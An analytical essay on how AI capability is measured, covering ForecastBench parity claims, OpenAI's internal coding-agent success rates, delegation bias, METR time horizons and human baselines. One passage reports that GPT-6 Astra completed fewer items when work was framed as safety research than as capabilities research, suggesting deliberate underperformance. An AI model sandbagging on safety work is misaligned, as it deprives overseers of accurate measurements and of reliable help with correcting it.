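Suppose the true chance was 70%. The forecaster who said 80% can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.64 = 0.22, while one who said 70% can expect 0.21. So forecasters do best on average by giving the probability they believe. But luck matters a lot on a single question, because the worse forecaster gets the better score whenever the law passes, which happens 70% of the time. It would take roughly 340 independent questions like this one for the expected difference between their average scores to be twice its standard error.

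ForecastBench now mainly reports a Brier Index, which converts Brier scores to a scale from 0% to 100%. A forecaster who always guesses 50% scores 50%, and one with perfect foresight scores 100%. The conversion doesn't change anyone's rank, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*.

### Models against superforecasters

Claims that AI has caught up with superforecasters go back to *AIA Forecaster* (2025), whose system's results on ForecastBench were statistically indistinguishable from theirs. In early 2026, however, the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* found that superforecasters still led the best models by 0.017 Brier points. That is roughly the penalty for missing the true probability by 13 percentage points on every question (0.13² ≈ 0.017). The models had improved by 0.015 points in a year, and the institute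 projected that they would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027.

By July, the Forecasting Research Institute thought AI systems had probably matched superforecasters. The best system in its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* came from the company Cassi AI. It combines several models, searches for recent information, and uses another model to produce the final forecast. If this system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the measured one would occur by chance 41% of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figures were between 14% and 16%. These results are consistent with both equal accuracy and a small human lead.

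The comparison also depends on human forecasts from 2024. At the time of the earlier analysis, the newest models and the superforecasters had answered no questions in common, so the institute adjusted the scores for difficulty. Such an adjustment needs a link between the two sets of questions, such as an older model that answered both. Suppose superforecasters beat that model by 0.06 on the 2024 questions, and a new system beats it by 0.06 on the 2026 questions. The new system then looks as good as the superforecasters. But if the older model did worse in 2026 only because its knowledge was out of date, the new system would look better than it is.

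Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to the parity claim mainly for these reasons. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the Forecasting Research Institute gives the same caveat and planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026. Those should be much more informative than any further adjustment of the old data.

The market questions have a different problem. Forecasters see the current market price, so a system can score well by copying it. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench did worse than the price they were given. None clearly did better after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. (With 527 tests at the usual 5% threshold, about 26 forecasters would appear to beat the price by luck.) Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median forecast came closest to doing so.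 Their similar scores could therefore reflect equally good judgement, or that both stayed close to the price.

Dataset questions avoid that problem, and AI's lead is clearest on them. In July, 17 systems ranked above the superforecasters in preliminary results. But these questions suit computers because they reward looking up a lot of data and calculating how often something has happened before. Market questions more often concern unusual events, for which past frequencies are less helpful.

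Good Judgment points out that most of the questions resolved so far are about the near future. A system that can predict next month's share prices or inflation may still be poor at predicting which of six experiments will look worthwhile a year from now. ForecastBench could test forecasts that far ahead, but by the time the outcomes are known, newer models will have replaced the ones that made the forecasts.

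## What AI companies observe in their own research work

AI companies can also observe how agents perform on research tasks that their own staff assign. Unlike simulated shops and forecasting questions, these tasks weren't designed as tests or adjusted to make them easy to score. According to Naam, OpenAI has released far more of this data than Anthropic, and Google is starting to release it too.

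### How OpenAI counts successes

OpenAI described its method in September 2026. An AI agent classified researchers' sessions with coding agents by whether the task succeeded and whether the researcher had to intervene. OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would have needed. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain and didn't plot success rates based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. "Researcher" meant anyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

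Excluding tasks with uncertain outcomes probably removes many of the tasks that are hardest to verify. For example, if a researcher asks an agent which of six experiments to run, the session ends with a recommendation but no evidence of whether it was good. The exclusion can also distort the success rate. If 40 of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 40 clearly fail and 20 are uncertain, the published rate would be 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%.

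The classifier may also misjudge outcomes that look certain. On the Remote Labor Index, a model judge that agreed with people about older models' work passed newer models' work more than twice as often as people did. A similar error at OpenAI would make agents seem to improve faster than they do.

People find some mistakes only after they consider the work finished. In October 2026, OpenAI released a set of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

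### What OpenAI found

In November, OpenAI published new estimates of how often agents complete tasks without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that OpenAI had updated its method for the comparison between March and October.

| Estimated human time | Success without intervention, March | Success without intervention, October |
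|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents did worse on the longer tasks in both months, but by less than a constant hazard would predict. In October, they succeeded on 46% of the shorter tasks, so a constant hazard would imply 21% (0.46²) on the longer ones. The actual rate was 35%. One possible explanation is that researchers hand over a long task only when it looks unusually easy.

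Many of the remaining tasks succeeded with help. In September, OpenAI reported that over half of successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had involved at least one intervention. Counting those tasks as successes would therefore have more than doubled the success rate for tasks of that length.

The results also varied widely between kinds of work. From 1 August to 18 October, agents' estimated success rate without help was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code that runs a finished model for its users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, says agents failed 75% of the coding tasks, but that figure includes any they finished with help.

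This contrast doesn't fit the idea that agents do best where results are easiest to verify. An engineer can test serving code by measuring its speed and checking its outputs, while a warning about a training run may stay in doubt until the run is over. But the two kinds of task may differ in length and difficulty too. A high success rate at monitoring could also be easy to achieve if most runs are healthy. If four in five checks should find nothing wrong, an agent that always reported "no problem" would be right 80% of the time but miss every real problem.

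A measured shortfall may reflect an agent's unwillingness as well as its inability. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of graded items when the work was framed as safety research and about 16% when it was framed as capabilities research.

### What the researchers think

OpenAI also interviewed its researchers and surveyed 101 people. Interviewees criticised agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop", low-quality output that someone has to sort through. Yet the median survey respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to have the best agents for three months.

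These opinions are compatible because an agent that fails half the time can still save a lot of work if its user can quickly spot the failures and run several attempts at once. Over two-thirds of researchers typically had four or more agents running at once at the busiest moment of their day. The survey question about the smaller team was hypothetical, though.

In the interviews, researchers also credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI asked about, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped to produce key insights for the initial training of GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge over agents in coming up with ideas. These accounts suggest that agents are starting to contribute to work that calls for judgement. They don't show how often agents' ideas are good, because people are more likely to remember a suggestion that worked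 than the many they discarded.

OpenAI sorted agents' output by type of research work and found that high-level planning was still a very small share of it in August. These usage records are only weak evidence about how reliably agents plan, because researchers may have learned that agents plan badly or may prefer to make those decisions themselves.

### People choose what to delegate

The biggest problem with this kind of data is that researchers choose which tasks to give agents, and they change those choices as the agents improve. The success rate can then stay flat even while agents get better at everything. The following example uses invented numbers for 100 tasks in each month, each of which would take a person about three hours.

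| Kind of task | Tasks delegated in March | Success rate in March | Tasks delegated in October | Success rate in October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 50 | 80% | 20 | 90% |
| Moderately difficult | 50 | 40% | 40 | 70% |
| Very difficult | 0 | 10% if delegated | 40 | 35% |
| All delegated tasks | 100 | 60% | 100 | 60% |

The agent improved on every kind of task, but its overall success rate stayed at 60% because researchers gave it harder tasks. If they had kept giving it the same mix of tasks as in March, the rate would have risen to 80%.

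Changes in delegation can also make an agent look more reliable when it hasn't improved. If researchers had learned to give the same agent 90 routine tasks and 10 moderately difficult ones, its success rate would have risen from 60% to 76%. Sorting tasks by length doesn't remove either error, since every task in the example is equally long.

OpenAI warned that changes in what researchers delegate may have affected its comparison, but it isn't clear in which direction. Its September analysis found that researchers were increasingly handing over longer and higher-level tasks. If tasks also became harder within each band, progress would look slower than it was. But researchers may also have learned which requests tend to fail and stopped making them, which would make progress look faster. OpenAI could estimate the effect by giving the March model a sample of the October tasks, although it would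 have to recreate the code and data as they were at the time of each request.

Anthropic's figures have a similar weakness. The company estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The estimate weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. The Rundown AI points out that this estimate and OpenAI's success rate measure different things. Claude's share could grow because it becomes more reliable, or because staff give it more work and correct its mistakes.

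An experiment can avoid the problem by giving every participant the same task. METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), gave participants eight hours of active working time to make the same fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) script run faster. METR randomly assigned each participant to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved with Opus 4.6 in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

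Random assignment makes this much better evidence of improvement than a company's usage records, but METR measured people and agents working together, so the result doesn't show how reliable either model is alone. Running time is also easy to check. In a version for hard-to-verify work, participants could plan a research project, and experts could grade the plans without knowing which model had helped.

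### Naam's comparison with benchmarks

Naam's ratios of 33 and 41 compare two estimates of the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time. The first is based on what OpenAI and Google recorded inside their companies, with the Google data taken from the model card Google published for Gemini 4 Argon. The second is the length benchmarks predict, which Naam reconstructed from Epoch Capabilities Index scores.

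Naam compares benchmark horizons with internal estimates in two ways. The first uses the 26.7-hour horizon for the best models on 1 September, which is 133 times the internal estimate for OpenAI and 177 times the one for Google. This implies internal estimates of about 12 and 9 minutes. The second uses matched models on both sides and gives ratios of 33 and 41. If the internal estimates are the same in both comparisons, the benchmarks predict horizons of 6 to 7 hours for the matched models.

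The matched ratios are fairer because they don't penalize a company's agents for falling short of a stronger model. They are also more consistent with METR's own measurements. METR's longest 50% horizon in November, 27 hours, implies an 80% horizon of 8.7 hours if the hazard is constant, or about 2.5 hours if success falls as gradually as it did for Claude Opus 4.5. Those horizons are 43 and 12 times Naam's estimate for OpenAI, so a ratio of 33 is within the range and 133 is far above it.

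The internal 80% horizon is also hard to estimate. OpenAI's October success rates for the two bands above were 46% and 35%, so estimating the horizon from them requires extrapolating to much shorter tasks. The table shows the results of fitting METR's logistic curve to those two bands, with each band placed at its geometric midpoint (2.8 and 5.7 hours).

| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
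| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October figure of 16 minutes is close to Naam's 12. But if the two October success rates were 48% and 33%, the 80% horizon would be 34 minutes, and if they were 44% and 37%, it would be under 4 minutes. An error of 2 percentage points in each rate can change the 80% horizon almost tenfold. The 50% horizon would vary much less, between 1.6 and 2.6 hours. Success rates for shorter tasks would make the 80% horizon more certain.

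Errors in the estimated human times probably make the 80% horizon too short. If the classifier puts some one-hour tasks in the two-to-four-hour band and some three-hour tasks in the next band up, the bands' success rates become more similar. The fitted curve is then too flat, and for the same 50% horizon, a flatter curve gives a shorter 80% horizon.

The trend also depends on the success rate chosen. Naam finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend predicts. The table shows similarly slow growth at 80% since March, but the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, a doubling time of about five months, which is just outside METR's interval of 2.1 to 4.9 months. So company records don't clearly show that agents are improving much more slowly on real research than on benchmarks. Agents may be improving mainly at tasks they used to fail, without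 yet becoming dependable on easier ones.

### Objections to the ratios

Naam's post lists three objections from critics: the Epoch Capabilities Index may be the wrong measure, Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, and some of the tasks that staff delegate may be impossible.

Comparing OpenAI's records directly with METR's measurements avoids the problem with the index. At 50% success, METR's 27 hours is about 12 times the 2.2 hours fitted to OpenAI's October data. This gap is still large, and it depends less on extrapolation than the ratios at 80% success do.

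If Anthropic is far ahead of OpenAI, part of this 12-fold gap could come from comparing OpenAI's agents with Anthropic's model. That lead would matter less for Naam's ratios of 33 and 41, which compare matched models. Naam can't test the objection properly because Anthropic hasn't published comparable records.

Impossible tasks are a more serious problem for any comparison at 80%. A researcher may ask an agent to fix a fault that is in someone else's system, or to get a result that the data don't support. If one request in five is impossible, even a perfect agent succeeds only 80% of the time. If that was true in both of OpenAI's bands, the fitted 80% horizon on the possible tasks would have more than doubled, from 19 minutes in March to 44 minutes in October, instead of barely changing. This would account for much of the apparent slowness, but a large gap with the benchmarks would remain.

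METR and OpenAI may also measure human time differently. METR times people who are new to a project, while an estimate for a task at OpenAI may assume someone who knows the code. If that person works three times as fast as a newcomer, OpenAI's 2.2 hours corresponds to 6.6 hours on METR's scale, and the 12-fold gap shrinks to fourfold. Nobody has measured the actual difference in speed on these tasks.

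Naam's explanation is that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks and leave out the messiness of real work. METR's results partly support this, because Kwa and colleagues found that agents did worse on messier tasks than task length alone would predict. But messy work can still be easy to verify, and agents could fail at it because of missing context, unclear requests or unfamiliar internal tools. If OpenAI still excludes uncertain outcomes, the gap appears even among tasks whose results the classifier could establish.

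### Research speed at Anthropic

METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR studied the speed of research, not the success rate of individual tasks.

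METR's main estimate was 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), but it fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to more complex work.

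Outsiders can't check the most important parts of this argument. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its overall conclusions, but it added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

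METR saw no bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI.) The redaction matters especially for work that calls for judgement, such as choosing experiments. If agents can write code quickly but can't choose good experiments, that should eventually limit the pace of research, and readers can't tell how thoroughly METR examined this possibility.

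In a comment on METR's report, posted in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a collection begun in 2024), nostalgebraist (2024) offers a rival explanation for the acceleration. According to the comment, OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's models had a similar change only in late 2025. Anthropic may therefore have sped up because it adopted large-scale reasoning training later, not because agents helped. METR also thought that factors other than AI had probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, so the disagreement is mainly about what has sustained it since.

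*Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI's data count against METR's conclusion. If agents had nearly doubled the speed of research at Anthropic, OpenAI should be seeing large gains from its own similar models. Its researchers' use of coding tools has grown about tenfold since July, but the number of experiments per researcher has almost levelled off. This is only weak evidence against METR's conclusion, because computing power also limits how many experiments a company can run, and research could speed up without more experiments if agents helped people choose better ones or prepare them with fewer mistakes.

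## What a comparison with human experts can show

OpenAI's records show how often agents finish the tasks that researchers give them, but not how often the researchers would have finished the same tasks themselves. Studies that test people can also be misleading, because "human expert" may mean either the engineer who wrote a program or a contractor seeing it for the first time.

Wei and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines used in evaluations of AI models. They concluded that the methods were neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support firm claims about whether models outperform people. They also published a checklist for designing a baseline, recruiting people, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. For long tasks, the most important details are how well the people knew the project, how long they had, what they earned, which tools they could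 use and who graded the work.

The choice of tasks can also create a gap between people and models. Suppose people and a model each answer 70% of questions correctly, and a designer keeps only the questions the model got wrong. The model then scores 0%, while people might still score 70%. METR doesn't select tasks this strictly, but it says it mostly builds tasks that models can't yet do and might manage within a year or two (METR, 2026). It acknowledges that this could bias the comparison, even though it tries to make each task equally fair to people and models.

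### People who know the project

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the paper that introduced time horizons, compares the maintainers of one of METR's code repositories with outside contractors. The maintainers fixed problems in the repository as part of their normal work, and the contractors then attempted four of the same problems. Maintainers graded the results, giving 1 to code that was ready to merge, 0.75 to code with only trivial flaws, and 0.25 to code that needed changes first.

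| Problem | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | Extra time | Contractor's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 1 | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 76 minutes | 1 |
| Issue 8 | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 93 minutes | 0.25 |
| Issue 9, second part (slightly altered for the contractor) | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 64 minutes | 1 |
| Issue 11 | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 88 minutes | 0.75 |

The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers, but the extra time was similar for all four problems, averaging about 80 minutes. The contractors may have needed a roughly fixed amount of time to learn the code, and then worked about as fast as the maintainers. Four problems are too few to settle this, especially since three of them took the maintainer only five minutes.

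The difference matters a lot for long tasks. A 27-hour task on METR's scale would take a maintainer 1.5 to 5.4 hours if contractors always take 5 to 18 times as long, but more than 25 hours if they only need an extra 80 minutes. Assuming that OpenAI's estimates of human time are for someone who knows the code, a constant multiplier of 12 could explain the whole gap between METR's 27-hour horizon and the 2.2 hours fitted to OpenAI's records, while a fixed 80 minutes would only reduce it from 12-fold to about eightfold. Timing maintainers and newcomers on the same ten-hour tasks would help show which is closer to the truth.

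Kwa and colleagues also gave the problems to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. The models succeeded about as often as METR's curve predicted from the contractors' times, but much less often than it predicted from the maintainers' times. Issue 11, for example, required adding simple comments to ten files. The maintainer needed less than five minutes, but the models failed on all of their roughly 30 attempts.

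However, contractors often didn't know the project's tools or statistical methods, while the models knew them but struggled with the wider context of the code. Two tasks that each take a contractor 90 minutes could therefore differ greatly in difficulty for a model, if one takes that long because of an unfamiliar tool and the other because the code is complicated. These models are from 2024, so current ones may handle the context better.

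Knowing the project also made people better graders. When two maintainers graded the same work, their scores correlated at 0.88 to 0.91, compared with only 0.5 to 0.6 for contractors. Maintainers took 3.5 minutes to grade each solution, while contractors took eight. Studies that hire outsiders to grade specialised work may therefore get much noisier scores, which shrink the measured gap.

### Skill, pay and people who give up

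METR's baseliners know less about the project than ordinary employees do, which makes tasks look longer, but Kwa and colleagues think they are much more skilled than the average software engineer, which makes tasks look shorter. METR expects that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would finish sooner than the baseliners. The same agent could therefore outperform a typical engineer but still be behind the engineers whose work an AI company most wants to automate.

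Pay affects both who takes part and how hard they try. In the original study, baseliners earned bonuses for completing a task and for finishing faster than others. Kwa and colleagues found that the bonuses encouraged some baseliners to guess or give up early so they could move on to tasks where they expected to earn more. Other baseliners lacked the right expertise. Of about 460 attempts at tasks from HCAST, the larger of the two suites of long tasks, 286 succeeded.

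The human success rates in this study are probably too low. METR paid people for up to eight hours per task, so Kwa and colleagues would have expected a human 50% horizon of around eight hours, but they measured about 1.5 hours. A model could exceed the measured horizon and still not outperform a professional who had a good reason to finish.

For the November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues recruited people at $200 to $350 an hour to provide human baselines. They ran formal baselines on only three tasks, all relatively easy to verify, and the lengths of most of the long tasks are estimates. The update gives good evidence that models are improving, but little formal evidence on whether experts' lead over models is larger on work that is hard to verify.

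### Errors in human times

METR calculates a task's length only from successful attempts. Suppose one person finishes in one hour, another in four, and a third gives up after eight. The geometric mean of the two successful times is two hours. If the third person would have finished after 16 hours, including that time would make the task four hours long. METR leaves out failed attempts because many people failed for reasons that don't apply to models, such as boredom or interruptions. But when people fail because a task is hard, the method underestimates its length.

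ErnestScribbler, whose reanalysis found that METR's doubling times were robust, also tested how such errors affect the time horizons. Accounting for failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%, which would bring a 27-hour horizon to about 35 to 40 hours. Including the uncertainty in human times widened the confidence intervals by 14%.

A systematic error could have a much larger effect. People often take very different amounts of time to do the same task, and METR may have timed mostly fast people or mostly slow ones. ErnestScribbler found that an error as large as the typical spread between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the reported horizon were 27 hours, the true one could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The growth rate would barely change, but it would be hard to say whether an agent can do a day's work or a week's.

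The growth rate is robust only if the error is similar for short and long tasks. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR timed more skilled people on its harder tasks, and has asked METR for the data. If METR did, long tasks would look shorter than they are. For example, suppose models' time horizon grows from 1 hour to 32 hours in 20 months, measured by the speed of a typical professional. That is five doublings, or one every four months. If the people timed on the longest tasks were twice as fast as typical professionals, the final horizon would appear to be 16 hours, which is four doublings, or one every five months.

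This bias could arise even if METR assigned people to tasks at random. On long tasks, often fewer than half of METR's baseliners succeeded, and those who did were probably among the strongest. Calculating a task's length from their times therefore compares the model with stronger people on long tasks than on short ones. To correct for this, researchers would need to know who attempted which task, so that they could compare how fast the same people were on other tasks.

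Estimated task lengths could also distort the trend. Cotra notes that they are more common among long tasks, and if METR's estimates for those tasks are too high, progress will look faster than it is. Tom Cunningham of METR has pointed out that such errors could have led METR to misjudge how much progress accelerated in 2025.

Human completion time can also be a poor measure of how hard a short task is for AI. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that people spent 25% to 75% of their time on 5-to-15-minute tasks reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Long instructions slow a person down without necessarily making the task harder for a model, which can read them in seconds. This may partly explain why Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI barely rises as human completion time goes from 2 to 30 minutes.

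### Comparing success rates directly

METR's horizon measures task length by how long people take, but people also fail some tasks. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes instead measuring the longest task length at which a model is still more reliable than METR's human baseliners. The post finds that this length doubled every 1.9 months, while METR's 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. It estimates, with substantial uncertainty, that models will match people at all task lengths around 2026 or 2027.

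The new measure grows faster mainly because people's success falls more gradually with task length than models' success does. If the human curve is *r* times as steep as the model's, and both keep their slopes, each doubling of the model's 50% horizon moves the crossing point by

1/(1 − *r*) doublings

The post's two growth rates differ by a factor of about 3.6, which would correspond to an *r* of about 0.72. The rates are therefore consistent with models having improved no faster than METR found.

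This measure captures the gap more directly than METR's, but it depends heavily on the human success rates, which are probably too low. If people's 50% horizon were eight hours instead of 1.5 and *r* were still 0.72, the crossing point would be at tasks about 75 times shorter. A model that seemed to beat people on all tasks up to 75 hours would beat them only on tasks up to one hour. Better data on people would therefore be more useful than more data on models for determining when models overtake people.

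### When more time changes the winner

The result of a comparison can depend on how long each side works, even when the people and tasks are the same. RE-Bench (2024) compared AI agents with human experts on seven problems. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts, they scored about twice as high as the best agent.

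Agents appear far better than experts if the comparison is made only at two hours, and far worse if it is made only at 32 hours. People may have spent much of the first two hours reading the code and planning, which produces no score, while agents could start changing the code within minutes. Agents then gained less from extra time. The results are therefore better evidence about how agents and experts use time than about which group is better at research.

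Agents have improved a lot since then. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested on coding and optimisation tasks. In METR's time-horizon suite, an attempt at a RE-Bench problem succeeds if it reaches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. Claude Opus 4.6 had high success rates on four of these problems, so it nearly always did at least as well on them as the average person did in about eight hours. That doesn't show that it would beat the best person, or a team with a month.

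One RE-Bench problem is especially relevant to work that is hard to verify. The agent has to predict the best combination of model size and number of training steps for a large training run, using only experiments with less than a fiftieth of the computing power. A program scores the prediction afterwards, but the agent can't try the large run. A research group needs similar judgement when it can run only one big experiment. Giving people and agents more problems like this, with several different time limits, would show whether extra time helps agents less when they can't check their answers.

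### Equal money and repeated attempts

Giving agents and human experts the same number of hours may be unfair, because an agent can do in one hour what takes a person many hours, and many copies of it can run at once. A company may care more about what each achieves for the same money. Researchers can also let the agent make *k* attempts and keep the best one, a standard called best-of-*k*.

Suppose an expert who earns $150 an hour has a 70% chance of completing a task in eight hours, at a cost of $1,200. An agent has only a 20% chance, but each attempt takes an hour and costs $60. The expert is far ahead on a single attempt. In eight hours, though, the agent can make eight attempts, and if these are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 83% (1 − 0.8⁸).

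With equal money, the result depends on what it costs to check each attempt:

| Expert's time to check one attempt | Cost per attempt, including the check | Attempts for $1,200 | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, because a program does it | $60 | 20 | 99% |
| 30 minutes | $135 | 8 | 83% |
| 4 hours | $660 | 1 | 20% |

The agent is ahead of the expert when checks are free or quick but well behind when a check takes four hours, even though it is equally capable in all three rows. Slow verification can therefore widen the practical gap between agents and experts even if it has no effect on how often a single attempt succeeds.

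METR has tried comparing what humans and AI models achieve for the same money on a real problem. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, contributors had made training 33 times as fast through 82 improvements. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and asked Claude Opus 4.6 to estimate the work behind each improvement. Both methods gave about 16 hours of human work for each 1% gain in speed, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to try to improve an already highly optimised version.

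METR estimates that people would achieve a gain of about 4% for $10,000, so an agent that spent the full $10,000 would have to achieve more than that to be cheaper. The models made only small contributions. But the 4% threshold depends on the assumed wage. At $350 an hour, the top rate for METR's recent baseliners, a 1% gain would cost $5,600 and people would achieve only about 1.8% for $10,000. An agent that achieved a 3% gain for $10,000 would be cheaper than people at $350 an hour but more expensive than people at $150.

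METR considers its estimate of the human time needed very uncertain. If the 16 hours are an average over the whole contest, they probably understate the time needed for the next 1% improvement, because people had already found the easiest improvements when the agents started. The contributors also told METR that they spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work, so counting only the time spent on successful ideas would greatly understate the human time needed.

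The price of a task isn't a reliable substitute for its length, either. METR notes that a job's price did not correlate with a model's success rate on SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's collection of paid freelance software jobs. More expensive jobs should generally take longer, and METR doesn't know why price and success rate were uncorrelated.

### Experts who work with AI

Human baselines also depend on whether people use AI. RE-Bench's baseliners could use AI tools, and Kwa and colleagues think this may have raised their scores. *WeirdML Time Horizons* instead uses language models' estimates of how long a median AI researcher would need without AI. According to the post, people with AI help would finish sooner, which would lower the horizon of an equally capable model. This makes horizons from the two projects hard to compare, even for the same model.

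Defining task length as the time a person needs with the best available AI assistant would distort trends. In the pilot described earlier, people with Claude Fable 5 needed 4.4 hours to match what people with Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Under this definition, that eight-hour task would become a 4.4-hour task when Fable 5 came out, and an agent with an eight-hour horizon would seem to get worse without changing. Unaided people are a more stable standard, but that standard is becoming less relevant because few companies still choose between an agent and an expert who works without one.

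Experts who will work without AI are also becoming harder to find. METR had found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers about 20% slower in early 2025, and it began a larger experiment that August. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain why they no longer trust the new data. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do any of their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably changed who was willing to join.

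These refusals probably make AI look less useful than it is. Suppose AI makes half of developers 10% faster and the other half twice as fast. If everyone in the second group declines to work without it, the experiment will find a speed-up of only 10%. Becker and colleagues also couldn't reliably measure the time spent on each task when developers ran several agents at once. If someone supervises three agents on three tasks for an hour, it isn't clear whether each task took an hour or 20 minutes.

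METR's pilot avoids the problem of people refusing to work without AI, because every participant uses AI and only the model differs. But it has no unaided group for comparison, so it can't show how much faster AI makes an expert.

A speed-up of 1.8 times could also reflect either a small or a large difference in the quality of the work. Suppose people with Opus 4.6 had cut the script's running time by 60% after 4.4 hours and by 62% after eight. People with Fable 5 would count as 1.8 times as fast if they reached 62% at 4.4 hours, a lead of only two percentage points. If the Opus 4.6 group had instead gone from 30% to 62%, the same speed-up would require a lead of 32 points. The time saved matters most to someone who needs a particular result, while someone with a fixed deadline would care more about the difference in running time.

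Even a reliable speed-up on one task doesn't show how much work a company could hand over to an agent, because someone still has to write instructions, wait for results, check them and fix mistakes. METR warns that halving the number of interventions a model needs may not halve the human time required, because the remaining failures will probably be more complicated. This could matter most for work that is hard to verify, where an expert may need longer to find a mistake than to fix it.
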